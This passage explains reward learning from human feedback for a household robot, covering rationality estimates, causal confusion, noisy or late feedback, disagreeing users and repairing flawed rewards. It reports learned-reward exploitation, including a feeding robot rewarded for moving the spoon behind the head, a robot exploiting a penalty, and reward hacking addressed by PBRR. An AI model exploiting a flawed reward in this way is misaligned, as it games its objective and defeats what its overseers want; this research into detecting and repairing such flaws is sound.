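The robot has to assume a value for β before it can interpret an answer. Suppose it starts by treating the owner as equally likely to mind about the rug or not. The owner does mind, and answers the same question twice, once correctly and once carelessly. A robot that assumes β = 1 then assigns an 88 percent probability to the owner not minding, because it treats a careless answer as almost impossible. With β = 0.1, that probability is only 51 percent, so the robot has a reason to ask again.

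Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied what happens when the assumed value of β is wrong. They proposed estimating β separately for each feedback format, since steering a robot through a whole task may be much harder than choosing between two clips. To estimate it, they told a person what to want, collected feedback, and found the β that best explained that feedback. The reward-inference method in the robot-arm study is based on this paper.

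In simulated grids, the fitted β gave much better results than a default of 1 when the feedback was very noisy. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, because the probability that the robot assigns to a mistaken answer under the person's true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. A designer without a good estimate should therefore choose a low value.

The best format also depended on β. Demonstrations were the most informative when the simulated person was reliable, but comparisons became more informative when the person made many errors. A careless demonstrator can do many uninformative things, while a comparison limits the person to two options that the robot chose.

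Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with consistent biases. Fitting β helped with people who were short-sighted or who focused on the most intense moments of an experience, but not with optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Optimism is a mistaken belief about what actions will do, like the false beliefs in the Elfie trial, and adjusting for random error doesn't remove it.

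The researchers tested the method with only seven real people, giving them slippery controls to make demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the robot could choose between the two formats. An owner at home may find calibration awkward, since they would have to spend time giving feedback according to preferences they don't have.

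The formula also assumes that people judge a clip only by the reward collected in it. They might instead consider where the robot ends up, and prefer a clip in which it crosses the rug but finishes beside the goal. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) examined this with 1,812 preferences from 50 people in a simulated delivery task. It proposes that people judge behaviour by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best the robot could have done.

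### Right answers, wrong feature

A robot can learn the wrong penalty even from perfect answers. Suppose every rug the owner has commented on lies under a window. Sunlight then predicts the owner's disapproval as well as the rug does. A robot that learns to avoid sunlight will make no mistakes in those rooms, but it will cross a rug in a dark hallway. Researchers call this causal confusion, because the model relies on something that accompanies the cause.

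*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this error in a simulated robot that spoon-feeds a patient. A program that knew the true reward compared pairs of attempts, and a neural network learned a reward from 52,326 of these comparisons. The network predicted 97.6 percent of new comparisons correctly, but a robot trained on its reward succeeded in only 60 percent of attempts, compared with 99 percent for a robot trained on the true reward.

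In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a decrease in the signed distance to the mouth. That distance keeps falling as the spoon goes past the face and becomes negative behind the head. The network should have learned to reward a decrease in the absolute distance, which is smallest at the mouth. The learned reward gave the badly trained robot an average score of 277 and the properly trained one 124.

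The test comparisons missed the error because they came from the same kind of attempts as the training data. Training the robot to maximize the learned reward took it to places that neither set covered. *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* gives a related mathematical result, that in many settings no method can guarantee safety in the worst case when an agent optimizes a learned reward.

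Wrong answers make causal confusion worse. Tien and colleagues tried four kinds of noise, including flipping one label in ten at random. The networks still scored well on test comparisons, but the robots trained with them performed much worse.

Hiding a cause from the network was even worse. When the robot couldn't observe the food, it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4 percent of the time. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without observing the food. Information that a robot doesn't need for the task itself may therefore be essential for learning what people want.

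The researchers considered several remedies:

- Removing irrelevant features greatly improved a robot arm that had learned to spin instead of reaching for a target. It didn't help the feeding robot, whose network had misused a relevant feature.
- Penalizing the robot for straying from the training data made its performance worse, because the robot found ways to exploit the penalty too.
- Asking for new comparisons as the robot learns could expose the error, though they explored this only briefly.

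*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) proposes adding reasons to people's preferences. An owner who disapproves "because of the rug" rules out sunlight as the cause in a single answer. This seems promising because it takes only a few extra words, but it relies on the owner knowing the real reason. Tien and colleagues used only simulated answers, so their results don't show how well real people would correct the confusion.

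### Late and tired answers

Timing matters most for corrections. Suppose the robot moves one cell per second and the owner takes two seconds to react. By the time the owner presses stop, the box has crossed both rug cells and the robot is about to push it onto bare floor. The robot records a penalty of 0 for the rug and 10 for the floor, the reverse of what the owner meant. Saunders and colleagues avoided this problem with a real overseer by slowing the game down. A household robot could also slow down near anything unfamiliar, though its tasks would take longer.

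A tired owner may stop responding, and the robot treats silence as approval. Suppose the owner stops the robot at the rug on the first three trips, then fails to notice the next nine. The robot has three labels of 10 for rug pushes and eighteen of 0, so the average penalty is about 1.4. At w = 0.5, the robot takes the detour only if the penalty is above 4 per rug cell, so it takes the short route. It would be safer to record a 0 only when the robot has evidence that someone is watching.

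*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) notes that people often give less feedback as training goes on. This may be because they get tired, or because the learner has improved. In the paper's experiment, participants trained a simulated dog and rated each of its moves on a scale from praise and treats to scolding and a mild electric shock. They tended to reward a move if the dog had previously behaved badly and punish the same move if it had behaved well.

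An owner might likewise praise a robot for crossing one rug cell when it used to cross two. A robot that treats this praise as a fixed label will learn that crossing one cell is harmless. It could instead take the praise to mean "better than last time", and would then at least learn that the owner prefers it to cross fewer cells.

Adaptive feedback selection, which 30 people tested, accounts for the effort of giving feedback, but it assumes that a person's fiftieth answer takes as much effort as the first. In sessions that averaged only 25 minutes, Shaheen and colleagues found that participants' feedback on the icy maps was slightly more cautious in the first game than in the third. Feedback on the grassy maps did not change significantly.

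### Users who disagree

*Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022) argues that feedback is personal, depends on context and changes over time, so random error is a poor model of it. For example, suppose one resident of a household always chooses the detour and another always chooses the short route. If the robot pools their answers as if they came from a single owner, it gets a 50–50 split and may conclude that the owner is indifferent or answers at random, although both residents know what they want.

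Averaging has a different fault. It in effect makes the robot follow the majority, even if the outvoted resident owns the rug and has to clean it. If one of three residents disapproves of every rug crossing and the other two approve, the average penalty is 3.3 per cell, and at w = 0.5 the robot crosses the rug. If two of the three disapprove, it takes the detour.

The robot could keep a separate penalty function for each person, as the tolerance parameter θ in the original definition allows. Someone would still have to decide how to combine them. Using the highest penalty protects the resident who cares most, but it lets one very strict person put most of the house off limits. It seems reasonable to give a rug's owner the final say about the rug, but that rule is less helpful for noise in a shared kitchen.

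The survey about wet walls and bumpy rides found that people differ widely in what they tolerate, but did not test any way of settling their differences. Robot studies provide little guidance either. Even the larger ones in the review by Coroiu and colleagues did not recruit participants who represented the robots' intended users.

### Repairing a bad reward

Too many false objections can stop a robot from doing its task. Suppose the box-pushing robot gets a reward of 25 for a delivery and is also allowed to leave the box where it is. Given the mistaken answers about both surfaces, its better route scores −26, so it doesn't move the box. A cap on harm can cause the same failure, but ranking the task above avoiding harm prevents it.

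Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, try to keep corrections narrow in the first place. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), starts with the designer's reward and learns a correction g:

repaired reward = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the current reward and asks a person to compare its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as an older controller. It then adjusts g to fit the answers, with two restrictions:

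- If the designer's reward already ranks a pair correctly, g should stay close to zero for both trajectories.
- If it ranks a pair incorrectly, g should lower the reward of the rejected trajectory and leave the preferred one alone.

In the rug example, the designer's reward is −10 for the short route and −14 for the detour, but the owner chooses the detour. PBRR therefore has to lower the short route's reward by more than 4. The detour involves only pushes over bare floor, and its correction should stay near zero, so the penalty falls on the rug. The restrictions weaken over successive rounds in case the designer's reward is wrong in some other way.

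In tests on simulated pandemic policy, insulin dosing, traffic control and a tomato-watering grid, PBRR matched or outperformed every alternative, including methods that learned a reward from scratch, within the available number of comparisons. This was true even when the reference policy was random. In the insulin task, however, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse, so the repair had not removed every flaw.

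PBRR can recover from a designer's mistake, but an owner with false beliefs about slippery floors would still teach it a wrong correction. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a program to generate all the preferences from the true reward, with some random error, because collecting enough from experts would have been too expensive.

Another option is to find the bad answers and remove their influence. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) does this for language models. Its method identifies the training data that led to an unsatisfactory response, makes the reward model unlearn that data, and then retrains the language model. A robot with a random forest could do something similar more easily, but only after someone noticed the dirty rug. It could then trace the rug crossing to the two mistaken approvals, delete them and fit the forest again.
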